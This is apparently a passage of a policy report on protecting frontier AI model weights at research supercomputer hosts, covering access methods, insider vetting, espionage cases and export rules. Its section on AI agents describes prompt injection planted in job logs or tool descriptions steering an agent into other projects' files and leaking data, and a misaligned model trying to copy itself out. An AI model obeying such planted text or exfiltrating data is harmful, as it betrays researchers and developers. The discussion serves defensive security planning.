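A host can make it harder to hide data in results by fixing their format and rounding the numbers. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 10, which keeps about three digits, removes more than two-thirds of the space where data could be hidden. The host could also rerun the approved script on a separate machine and release only the results that match, much as Rinberg and colleagues do with text. That would catch someone who altered the results after the calculation. Catching a script that was designed from the start to hide data requires a person to read it and understand what it computes.

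Checked results work well for researchers who know what they are looking for but poorly for exploratory work, in which a researcher browses activations for hours until something looks odd. They also make replication harder, because researchers cannot publish the raw activations and other groups would have to apply to the same host to repeat the experiment. Large results such as feature dictionaries would have to stay on the host's systems, as would any fine-tuned version of the model, because it is a complete set of weights.

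### Confidential computing

Confidential computing mainly protects weights from the host, whose administrators cannot read the encrypted memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company now called Irregular, describes extending this protection to AI accelerators either by building it into the accelerator or by connecting the accelerator to a protected area of the main processor. Neither method protects the weights if the approved software includes a visitor's script that copies them.

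The pilot in *Double Blind Evals* combined encryption with mutual approval of code. One party starts the protected environment but gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off. The chip then issues a signed fingerprint of all the software inside, which both parties compare with the one they expected. Each party uploads its files and code, reads the other's code, and approves or rejects it. The program runs only after both approve, and the result goes to whomever they agreed on.

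Each side can black out secret parts of its code, as long as those parts call only approved functions that cannot access the network. In the pilot, rewriting all of Gemini's software to fit this rule would have taken Google too much work, and the evaluators accepted code they could not fully inspect. A developer whose weights are at risk might be less willing to accept unreadable code from a visitor.

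The pilot ran a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such accelerators joined by encrypted links, which the team plans to try next. *Double Blind Evals* reports a slowdown of under 5% and identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. At a host with hundreds of visitors, every new script would need that review.

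Confidential computing doesn't rule out any kind of research, but it makes debugging awkward because nobody can look inside a running program to see what went wrong. It is most useful at a university center, where a developer may have little reason to trust the administrators. A host would still need one of the other defenses against visitors.

### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would protect the weights from both visitors and administrators by sealing the whole model inside one tamper-resistant device. Gekker and colleagues describe a specialized accelerator that has no operating system and runs only the operations needed to use a model. It would store the weights in write-once memory, and fixed circuits would keep them separate from inputs and outputs. The device would destroy its secrets if somebody tried to open it.

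Nobody has built such a module yet. Leading firms estimate that making the hardware tamper-resistant against a state would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. An attacker could still use the module's outputs to train an imitation of the model, so they suggest returning only the few most likely next words, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

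Under those restrictions, the module would withhold activations, gradients and even the full list of word probabilities, leaving white-box researchers with little beyond black-box testing. Designers could add a few research functions, such as a built-in probe, but they would have to choose them years ahead, before anyone knew which methods would matter.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that builders could start on now, using proven technology such as data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facilities would have fixed software and limited connections, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers could use such a facility to answer questions about a model, but the fixed software would prevent them from running new experiments on its internals.

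### Working on site

Visitors could instead travel to the site that holds the weights and work at a terminal in a guarded room. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean room" for an isolated physical or digital environment where people can analyze sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues list document rooms, escorts and personnel screening among the measures that other industries use for outside inspectors.

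Visiting researchers can run their own code most safely on site, and RAND's SL3 rules allow this on an isolated network if no electronic device enters or leaves the room. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding even on site, so a host that followed it would lose this advantage of on-site work. A developer that wanted protection only to SL3 could reasonably follow RAND's rule.

The ban on electronics has to cover everyone, including staff and cleaners, because the danger comes from a hidden recorder or storage device. Nobody could copy out a frontier model by hand, since displaying a trillion weights at 10,000 per screen would take 100 million screens.

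On-site work excludes people who cannot travel and people the host will not admit, and visitors' nationality raises legal questions. It also limits how many researchers can take part. RAND's cap of 50 people with direct access is about 1% of the number who used Isambard-AI in its first year. A national laboratory already has guarded buildings and procedures for visitors, so it could set up such a room more easily than most universities could.

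### Smaller and older models

Much research doesn't need frontier weights. *NNsight and NDIF* examines 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. More capable open models were available by then.

Those figures show that researchers can learn a good deal from weak models, but researchers use them partly because large models need several machines and considerable engineering. *NNsight and NDIF* presents the gap as a problem to fix. A finding from a small model may not hold for a large one, and checking requires access to the large one.

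A developer could offer its older models, which are less attractive to steal once better ones exist. It could also offer a smaller model trained in the same way as its flagship, and keep the flagship for final tests. The SL5 draft similarly lets lower-risk models run outside the weight enclaves. This approach rules out examining a new model before its release, which is one of the main reasons for giving outsiders access. An old model can also remain dangerous, because any real help it gave with biological weapons when it was new is still available from it.

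Starting most visitors on smaller models seems the best default. A host might have 200 users on open and older models and 15 who have shown that their question requires the newest one. Its staff can feasibly read 15 people's code closely, but probably not 200 people's.

### AI agents with a researcher's account

Researchers increasingly let AI agents read job logs, repair scripts and submit jobs on supercomputers. The agent usually runs under the researcher's account, so it can do anything the researcher can. Aalto University in Finland has published advice for people who use coding agents on its Triton cluster.

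*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) warns of a "hijacked authorized agent", one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in material it reads. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job failed in one project. The agent follows an instruction planted in the log and opens files from her other project. She belongs to both projects, so the system allows every command and records nothing unusual.

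At a host, the first project might be practice work on an open model and the second a study of the closed one. The attacker would only need to put text where the agent will read it, such as in a shared folder, a software tool's description or a message from another agent. This would require neither the researcher's password nor a flaw in the system, and strong login checks do not help because the login is genuine.

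The agent may also leak data without anyone noticing. Many agents send what they read to a company's servers, where the underlying model runs, and this approved, encrypted connection can carry protected material. Li suggests limiting an agent to the files its current task needs, labeling where each piece of text came from, and controlling what the agent sends to the model. In an enclave with no outside connection, the agent would have to use a model inside the enclave, so it could not leak data this way.

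Li describes a threat but reports no measured attacks. A benchmark called TaskBound, meant to show how often such attacks work on supercomputers, is still in development. A cautious host could keep agents out of the enclave until someone has measured these attacks, although researchers who depend on agents would work more slowly.

Agents can also write code faster than people can review it. If an agent writes 200 scripts overnight and each takes 15 minutes to read, reviewing them takes 50 hours. AI reviewers could do much of this review, but the SL5 draft warns that attackers may write code designed to mislead them. The draft also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat. An agent may read text written by the model under study, so that model might be the source of the planted instructions.

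### What visitors learn without the weights

A cap on outgoing data will not stop visitors from leaving with valuable knowledge, even if they copy no weights. A developer may keep the model's number of layers and width secret, but anyone can memorize figures like the 120 layers and width of 16,384 in the calculation above. A visitor may also notice an unusual component, or infer from the activations how the company trained the model.

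Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show why such knowledge is worth stealing. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that learns a company's methods can apply them to every model it later trains, while a stolen model gradually goes out of date. The experts they consulted rated human spying and careless talk as highly feasible ways for attackers at every level to obtain such secrets.

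Deeper access to a model increases the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities alone can reveal part of a model's architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A university researcher who studies three developers' models and advises a start-up could do the same.

A host could hide some details of the model from visitors, for example by having its software refer to layers by arbitrary labels. *Double Blind Evals* lists masking a model's architecture as future work. Another safeguard is the "clean team", which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as people who see confidential information but take no part in their own organization's competitive decisions. Nondisclosure agreements deter honest people from careless talk but do little against a visitor working for a state.

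Fully protecting know-how would be incompatible with academic life. At the upper levels of the scale by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an organization may have to restrict researchers' travel and communication. They also note that a company can reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its methods. A developer that sends a model to a research host would probably have to accept this lower protection for its methods, and withhold any model whose architecture it values as much as the weights.

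## Vetting staff and limiting what insiders can do

A center's staff and some of its contractors usually have more control over its machines than any visiting researcher. A state that can't break in from outside can try to recruit one of these people or get its own agent hired.

### Who could copy the weights

Among insiders, system administrators can steal weights most easily. Linux enforces file permissions against ordinary users but not against root, so an administrator with root can usually open any file the machine can read. The administrator can also act as a researcher without knowing her password, switch off monitoring and delete the local record of doing so. Administrators manage large machines with tools that apply a change to every node at once, so one account often controls the whole system. An outsider who steals that account gets the same powers, so limits on administrators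 also help against hackers.

Storage staff run the file servers and backups, so they may be able to copy the weights without logging in to a compute node. Network staff can open a route out of an isolated system, or record internal traffic while a job loads the model. Vendor engineers often have a support login and replace broken parts on site. A failed disk they remove may still hold part of the model, and a replacement part they install may contain altered firmware.

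Cleaners and guards have no accounts, but they may be alone with the equipment at night. A cleaner can plug in a device that someone else built, and a guard can let in someone with the skills to attack the machine. Disk encryption protects the data if a disk is stolen, but not from an administrator who can use the keys.

RAND's SL3 rules would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Isambard-AI has about 20 administrators, who could fill that quota. If any other staff or vendor engineers could also copy the weights, a center of that size would have to keep some administrators from copying them.

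### Three vetting regimes

#### Ordinary university hiring

When hiring a system administrator, a university typically confirms the person's identity, right to work and references, and often checks for a criminal record. These checks take days or weeks, and many universities never repeat them. Gekker and colleagues warn that such commercial checks cannot show whether someone has contacts in a foreign intelligence service or could be blackmailed over money.

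Even identity checks can fail when a job is remote. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and some ran "laptop farms" to get into company systems. Meeting every new administrator in person would make such impersonation much harder.

#### Government clearances

A clearance is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. American agencies base the depth of vetting on how much damage someone in the job could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, which are roughly equivalent to Secret and Top Secret. A Q can also give access to nuclear weapon designs.

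The applicant fills in a long form, traditionally the SF-86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Deliberately lying on it is a crime. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and government records. For a Q clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, and some posts require a polygraph test. An Energy Department official then weighs the results, and applicants who are refused can appeal.

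An L clearance commonly takes several months and a Q clearance most of a year, though backlogs change these times a good deal. The government traditionally reinvestigated Q holders every five years and L holders every ten. It is now moving to continuous vetting, which uses automated checks to look for events such as an arrest or a new debt. MacGlashing writes in *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* that many organizations still rely on manual processes built for the old system, but her employer sells software to replace those processes.

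Britain's nearest equivalents are Security Check, which relies mainly on records, and Developed Vetting, which adds a long interview and a closer look at finances. The normal review periods are up to ten years for Security Check and seven for Developed Vetting. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security* (2017) says the questions may cover an applicant's partner and family.

#### The SL5 draft's private tiers

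The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assigns every job one of five "sensitivity levels", from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government form, and the employer checks it against sources a private organization may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the employer also interviews the applicant and their references.

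The duties also increase with each level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal-record checks to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most sensitive systems.

| Regime | Time before access | Re-check |
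|---|---|---|
| Ordinary university hiring | Days or weeks | Often never |
| Energy Department L | Several months | Traditionally every 10 years, now moving to continuous checks |
| Energy Department Q | Often most of a year | Traditionally every 5 years, now moving to continuous checks |
| SL5 draft, SenL-1 to SenL-5 | Not specified; provisional access is possible with extra safeguards | Every 18 months at SenL-1, every 13 months at SenL-5 |

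The private scheme repeats its checks more often than the old clearance system did, but each check can find less. An employer can ask about foreign contacts, for example, but can't check the answers against intelligence files. The drafters call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but say it is an open question whether any private vetting is enough for SL5. They suggest organizations may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority.

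The federal government may provide some of that help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum lists personnel vetting as one kind of assistance, but a university host would have to find out whether the offer covers it.

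A national laboratory has an advantage in vetting staff because it already has a clearance office. But the Energy Department normally clears people only for work that involves classified information, so some staff at an open-science supercomputer may not have an L or Q clearance. On a classified system, everyone with access should have a clearance.

### Insiders who passed their checks

#### Wen Ho Lee

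Wen Ho Lee had a Q clearance and worked in the division of Los Alamos National Laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. In the 1990s he moved a large amount of classified weapons data to an unclassified computer and then onto ten tapes. Investigators discovered this only in 1999, after the laboratory had fired him during a separate inquiry into the suspected loss of W-88 warhead secrets to China. The FBI never found evidence linking him to that loss, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2000), but seven of the tapes were missing.

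Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, and he spent nine months in jail awaiting trial. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data, and the government dropped the rest. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and apologized for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held him (ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*). Lee swore that he had never passed the secrets to anyone (The Irish Times' *Los Alamos scientist freed*).

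How serious Lee's actions were is still in dispute. The FBI director told the Senate in a *Statement for the Record* that Lee had tried to get back in after losing his access, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve, and had deleted files to hide what he had done. The director of Sandia National Laboratories testified that the data would help someone build anything from a simple bomb to the best American designs. But Time reported that John Richter, a veteran weapons designer at Los Alamos, told the court that 99% of the data was in the open literature. Critics accused investigators of singling Lee out because of his Chinese ancestry.

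Nobody disputes that a man with one of the government's highest clearances copied some of the laboratory's most sensitive files, or that the copying went unnoticed for years. Repeating his background check would probably not have revealed the copying. Requiring two people to approve any transfer off the classified system could have stopped him, whatever his intentions were.

#### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

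According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which got past Google's software for detecting data theft (WTTL's *Chinese Agent Nabbed Stealing AI IP from Google*). In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office on three days so that he would appear to be at work. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as a company's chief executive, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024).

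A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing. His lawyers argued at trial that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

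Vetting Ding more thoroughly in 2019 would probably not have helped, because he began copying three years later. A later check might have found his Chinese company, and the SL5 draft's limits on second jobs would have given Google a reason to ask. But he hid both outside positions, and a rule that depends on disclosure mostly catches people who are careless or honest. Universities also have reason to worry about detection, because Google has far more security staff than a university and still failed for more than a year to notice a theft that a judge considered feeble.

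Ding took documents, which are much smaller than a set of weights. His method would not work for two terabytes of data, though someone could use it to take an encryption key.

#### What the cases can show

Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered systems for the US National Security Agency, held a Top Secret clearance when he copied many classified files. After he revealed them in 2013, the agency began requiring two people for some administrator work.

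These cases show that a host can't rely on vetting alone. They can't be used to estimate how often vetting works, because all of them are failures of vetting or monitoring, and successes, such as rejecting an applicant with unexplained foreign income, rarely become public.

### Measures that do not depend on trust

#### Two-person approval

Under dual authorization, the system carries out a sensitive command only after two people approve it. The SL5 draft applies this to operations on the weights and requires at least one of the approvers to be a SenL-5 custodian. It describes the control as particularly important because private vetting is limited.

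Suppose 11 people at a center can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1% chance of working for a state. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^11 = 10.5%

If copying takes two people, the state must recruit at least two of the 11, and the chance of that is about 0.5%. This assumes that the state recruits each person independently. In practice, one recruit may bring in a friend or persuade an honest colleague that a request is routine. Ding's colleague scanned Ding's badge as a favor, which shows how the second person can fail. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder, and the second person should have the time and knowledge to refuse.

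Two-person approval must also cover the accounts that configure the approval system. Otherwise an administrator with root can simply turn it off.

#### Split keys

A center can encrypt the stored weights and divide the key among several people. In the simplest version, two people share the key. One holds a random string of bits, and the other holds the result of combining that string with the key. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. A more flexible scheme, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, can divide the key into five parts, for example, any three of which can rebuild it. The center can still decrypt the weights if two custodians are ill.

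Splitting the decryption key among custodians protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Once a job loads the model, an administrator may be able to read the weights from memory, unless confidential computing prevents it. The parts of the key should also be combined inside protected hardware, because anyone who sees the whole key can decrypt the weights without the other custodians.

#### Escorts

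The SL5 draft lets SenL-5 staff enter the secure area without an escort, but two of them must be present. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendor engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the center logs everything they do. An escort who doesn't understand the equipment may not notice an engineer installing a malicious part. The center should destroy failed disks instead of returning them to the vendor.

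#### Logs an administrator cannot change

One way to protect a log is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. An administrator who controls the machine could recalculate the whole chain, so the machine has to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the administrator can't reach. Isambard-AI's separate monitoring accounts follow this principle. An administrator can still stop the machine from sending entries, so the monitoring team should treat any gap as an alarm.

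Logs also need readers. A perfect record that somebody examines a month later will help investigators, but the weights will already be gone.

### Could a small team do this around the clock?

A year has 8,760 hours. After holidays, sickness and training, a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them, so keeping one post filled at all times takes

8,760 / 1,700 ≈ 5.2 people

A full version might look like this:

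| Post | On duty | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians, under the two-person rule | 2 | 10.3 |
| Monitoring of logs and alarms | 1 | 5.2 |
| Guards, so that one can respond while the other stays at the door | 2 | 10.3 |
| Total | 5 | 25.8 |

The total of 26 does not include managers, people to review researchers' code, or anyone to run the rest of the supercomputer. Davenport named three people who worked on Bath's Balena machine, and a team of that size would be far too small. Isambard-AI's 20 or so administrators could fill the custodian posts, but half of them would then do little else. Round-the-clock cover also gives more people access, which works against RAND's advice to keep that number small.

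A center could avoid most of this by opening the secure room only during working hours. Keeping two custodians present for 50 hours a week would take about three full-time staff, and four or five would allow for overlapping absences. At night the room would stay locked and alarmed while approved jobs continued to run, and a node that failed overnight would not be repaired until morning. One person on call should be able to disconnect the system, since that cannot expose the weights, but restoring the connection should require two people.

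Guarding and monitoring would still have to continue around the clock. A university could share guards with the rest of the campus and pay a company to watch the logs, as Isambard-AI does, without giving the company access to the weights. A national laboratory already has guards, so it would mainly need to add custodians and monitoring staff. A small university team can probably run a two-person rule during the day, but it would probably need outside help to run the whole scheme.

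### The costs to staff

Strict vetting requires people to reveal a great deal about themselves. Government investigators may look at debts, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media. Some of this information concerns relatives, who did not apply for the job. A university that ran its own vetting would hold all of this information, and its files would interest a foreign intelligence service because they list each custodian's weaknesses.

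Employment law limits private vetting. In California, an employer that orders an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what it covers, get written permission and offer a copy. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate," according to Just Security. The SL5 draft also questions whether the monitoring it proposes is feasible in California and in Illinois, where a biometric privacy law restricts how private employers collect fingerprints and face scans.

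Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the employer only a recommendation about access. That would avoid some of the legal problem but leave the employee with little to argue against. Candidates refused an American or British clearance normally have some right of appeal, and a university would need a similar procedure.

False suspicion is probably the most serious drawback of vetting, because spies are rare. Suppose one person in a staff of 500 works for a foreign state, and a vetting process flags 90% of spies and 5% of honest people. It will flag about 26 people, 25 of them innocent. A center can limit the harm by moving flagged staff to other work while it investigates, without cutting their pay or accusing them publicly. Lee's nine months in jail are an extreme example of what can happen when someone is suspected before there is evidence.

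Many good administrators would rather not accept strict vetting and access limits. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research, deter talented people and leave an organization dependent on a few individuals. Small centers would face that dependence first. If one of a center's four custodians resigned, the team might be short-handed for months while a replacement was vetted.

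## Foreign researchers, export rules and the China Initiative

Many people who study AI models at American institutions are not American citizens, so a host must also know which foreign nationals it may admit. Export law is the main legal limit for a university. The unclassified side of a national laboratory must also follow the Energy Department's access rules. Classified systems rarely raise this question, because normally only American citizens can get a clearance.

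### Deemed exports and fundamental research

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company would need a license to send a chip design to China, it also needs one to let a Chinese engineer read the design in California. The law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Green-card holders and refugees count as Americans for this purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

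Universities rarely need export licenses for foreign researchers because the regulations exclude fundamental research, in line with NSDD-189. A university keeps this exclusion even if an AI developer reviews papers before publication to check for proprietary information.

Like the directive, the exclusion covers what researchers discover about a model but not the developer's closed weights. A foreign researcher's access to the weights therefore depends on whether export law controls them.

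### The control on model weights

Export rules briefly covered some model weights, at least on paper. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the license requirement as worldwide. The threshold could rise, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A closed model was exempt if training it took less computing than matching the best published model would.

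The rule waived the deemed-export requirement for "permanent regular employees" of organizations based in the United States or 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. A Chinese citizen on a university's permanent staff could have worked with the weights without a license, while a visiting student from India would probably have needed one. A host in a listed place could receive weights without a license only if its storage met the rule's security guidelines.

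On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule's license requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, however. Congress's audit office, GAO, held in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that had to be submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised companies to keep checking transfers of weights against it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

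That uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule. The rescission also removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

As of December 2026, no American export control specifically covers model weights. Unpublished weights at a university probably fall under EAR99, the catch-all category for items that the regulations cover but do not list. Sharing EAR99 technology with a foreign researcher in the United States normally requires no license. The main exceptions concern people on government restricted lists and uses such as weapons programs. Export law would therefore probably not stop a university from giving a Chinese doctoral student white-box access to a frontier model. A developer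 that wanted to prevent such access would have to prohibit it in its contract with the host university.

Such a contract could create another legal problem, because American law generally forbids employers to turn away green-card holders and refugees over their citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. While 4E091 existed, a host could cite it as a reason for checking nationality. The host would now need another legal basis, at least for its own employees.

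#### Remote use

Foreign researchers often work from abroad. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has not treated the use of software on an American server as an export, provided that foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code or controlled technology. A service that runs approved experiments and returns small results would meet these conditions more easily than one that lets users copy parameters.

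The November rule narrows this position for data centers abroad. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced American chips to a data center if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to organizations based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators. A British or European host probably wouldn't reach it by running visiting researchers' computing jobs, but could by renting a large part of its machine to a Chinese company.

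### The Energy Department's access rules

National laboratories have a much stricter system. The Department of Energy's Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), took effect on 31 March. It applies to laboratory sites, information and technology, and treats green-card holders as foreign nationals.

When a Chinese computer scientist wants to join a project at Oak Ridge, a laboratory employee files a request describing the work, the technology involved and the benefit to the Department of Energy's mission. The applicant fills in a questionnaire, and the department searches other agencies' records for information about her before she starts. An American citizen must approve the request, and the approval lasts at most two years.

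The laboratory also checks her field against the department's science and technology risk matrix. If the matrix lists the field as restricted, the head of the department's local office must agree to continue, and the laboratory must explain how admitting her would benefit the United States. Counterintelligence staff then do extra vetting, and an under secretary makes the final decision.

This last set of checks does not apply to people who do research under a user agreement at one of the Office of Science's user facilities, which include the open-science supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley. These are the machines most likely to receive a developer's weights, yet nobody would have to assess whether the work was too sensitive for a particular visitor. The search of government records would still happen. A laboratory that hosted weights could avoid this exemption by keeping work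 on them outside its ordinary user program.

Berkeley Lab (2026) tells its staff to allow 60 days for reviews of people from countries on the department's sensitive list, with no way to speed them up. Each visit needs a new request, and approval at one laboratory does not carry over to another. Foreign employees go through the reviews again every two years.

#### The ban at weapons sites

Congress went further for the nuclear weapons sites. Section 3112 of the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and from weapons plants and naval reactor sites. Areas open to the public are exempt. The Energy Secretary or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration can make exceptions for individuals, but must certify to Congress that each one serves national security.

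The ban does not cover Oak Ridge's or Argonne's open-science machines. Because the law concerns admission to facilities, how it applies to remote accounts is less clear than how it applies to visits. Jay Tilden, the department's counterintelligence director, described it to Congress as a restriction on entering non-public areas (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025).

#### How many Chinese nationals have access

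Tom Cotton and Mike Lee's 23 June letter to the Energy Secretary gives the department's figures for fiscal 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

| Kind of access by Chinese nationals | Approximate figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 | Visits or visitors; the letter leaves this unclear |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 | Assignments or people; also unclear |
| Employment | 2,100 | Probably people |
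| Use of user facilities, on site and remote | More than 5,000 | Times accessed |

Adding these up would not give the number of Chinese nationals at the laboratories, because one scientist could be counted more than once, for example by making three visits and running jobs on a supercomputer all year. In an earlier letter, which MeriTalk reported in January 2026, Cotton and 11 other Republican senators put the number of Chinese nationals approved for access in fiscal 2024 at 3,200. That happens to equal the 2025 visits and assignments combined, so the 2024 figure may have left out employees.

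The user-facility figure is the most relevant to weights, but it combines users of telescopes, X-ray sources and supercomputers, whether they work on site or remotely. It therefore does not show how many Chinese nationals have an account on a machine that might host a frontier model.

### Foreign talent programs

Rules on talent programs are meant to cover American citizens paid by foreign governments, to whom nationality rules don't apply. Many governments recruit scientists abroad, often openly. American law calls a program "malign" if a country of concern or an organization based there sponsors it and it pays people for certain activities, such as passing on intellectual property without permission. The Energy Department's 2020 Order 486.1A forbids department and laboratory employees to join talent programs run by governments the department considers risky. Employees must also disclose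 other activities that those governments sponsor.

Compliance has been poor. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) examined all 89 disclosures received for fiscal 2021 and 2022 and found that 49 lacked required information. Laboratories failed nine times to submit a quarterly report, and the body responsible for reviewing the reports never did. One laboratory employee had falsely denied foreign involvement for three years.

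Department managers accepted the recommendations but objected that the inspectors had drawn broad conclusions about national security from a review of paperwork. The objection is partly fair, since an incomplete form does not show that information leaked. But disclosure is one of the few ways a laboratory would learn that an American employee also worked for an employer in Beijing, so a host should not rely on disclosure until the paperwork improves.

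### The China Initiative

The Justice Department tried to address the same problem through criminal law, but the effort ended badly. Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prioritize cases of Chinese trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. It also targeted what officials called "non-traditional collectors," including researchers at universities and laboratories.

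The Justice Department never published a full list of China Initiative cases or defined which cases belonged to it. *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own list in December 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Over time, the program shifted toward "research integrity" cases, in which prosecutors mostly accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funders.

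Some of the cases were serious. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology, and he received 20 years in prison. Another jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offenses and of lying about his part in China's Thousand Talents program. He was not accused of spying, and he was sentenced to two days in jail, which he had already served, and six months of house arrest.

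Several prosecutions of researchers failed. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting scientists accused of concealing ties to the Chinese military. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, after the jury at his first trial could not agree on a verdict. An FBI agent had admitted at the trial that he gave the university false information linking Hu to the Chinese military. In January 2022 the government dropped its case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer accused of leaving Chinese affiliations off an Energy Department grant application, after department officials said he had not been required to list them. Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas had his last remaining conviction reversed in 2024.

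Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no evidence of bias in the prosecutors' decisions. But he thought grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China and treated people of Chinese descent differently. The department continued to prosecute Chinese spying under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

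For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 42% were afraid to do research, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and far fewer may leave than have thought about it. A 2024 Stanford analysis found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, though the pandemic and better pay in China probably account for some of the increase.

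In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department, similar to the China Initiative, but the Senate did not take up the bill. In 2025 House appropriators called for the China Initiative's return.

### GAO's check for discrimination

The safeguards that replaced the prosecutions have had little testing. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) looked at how the five largest federal research funders guard against discrimination when they review scientists for foreign influence. All five had some safeguards, such as having several offices review each case, but none had assessed whether they worked.

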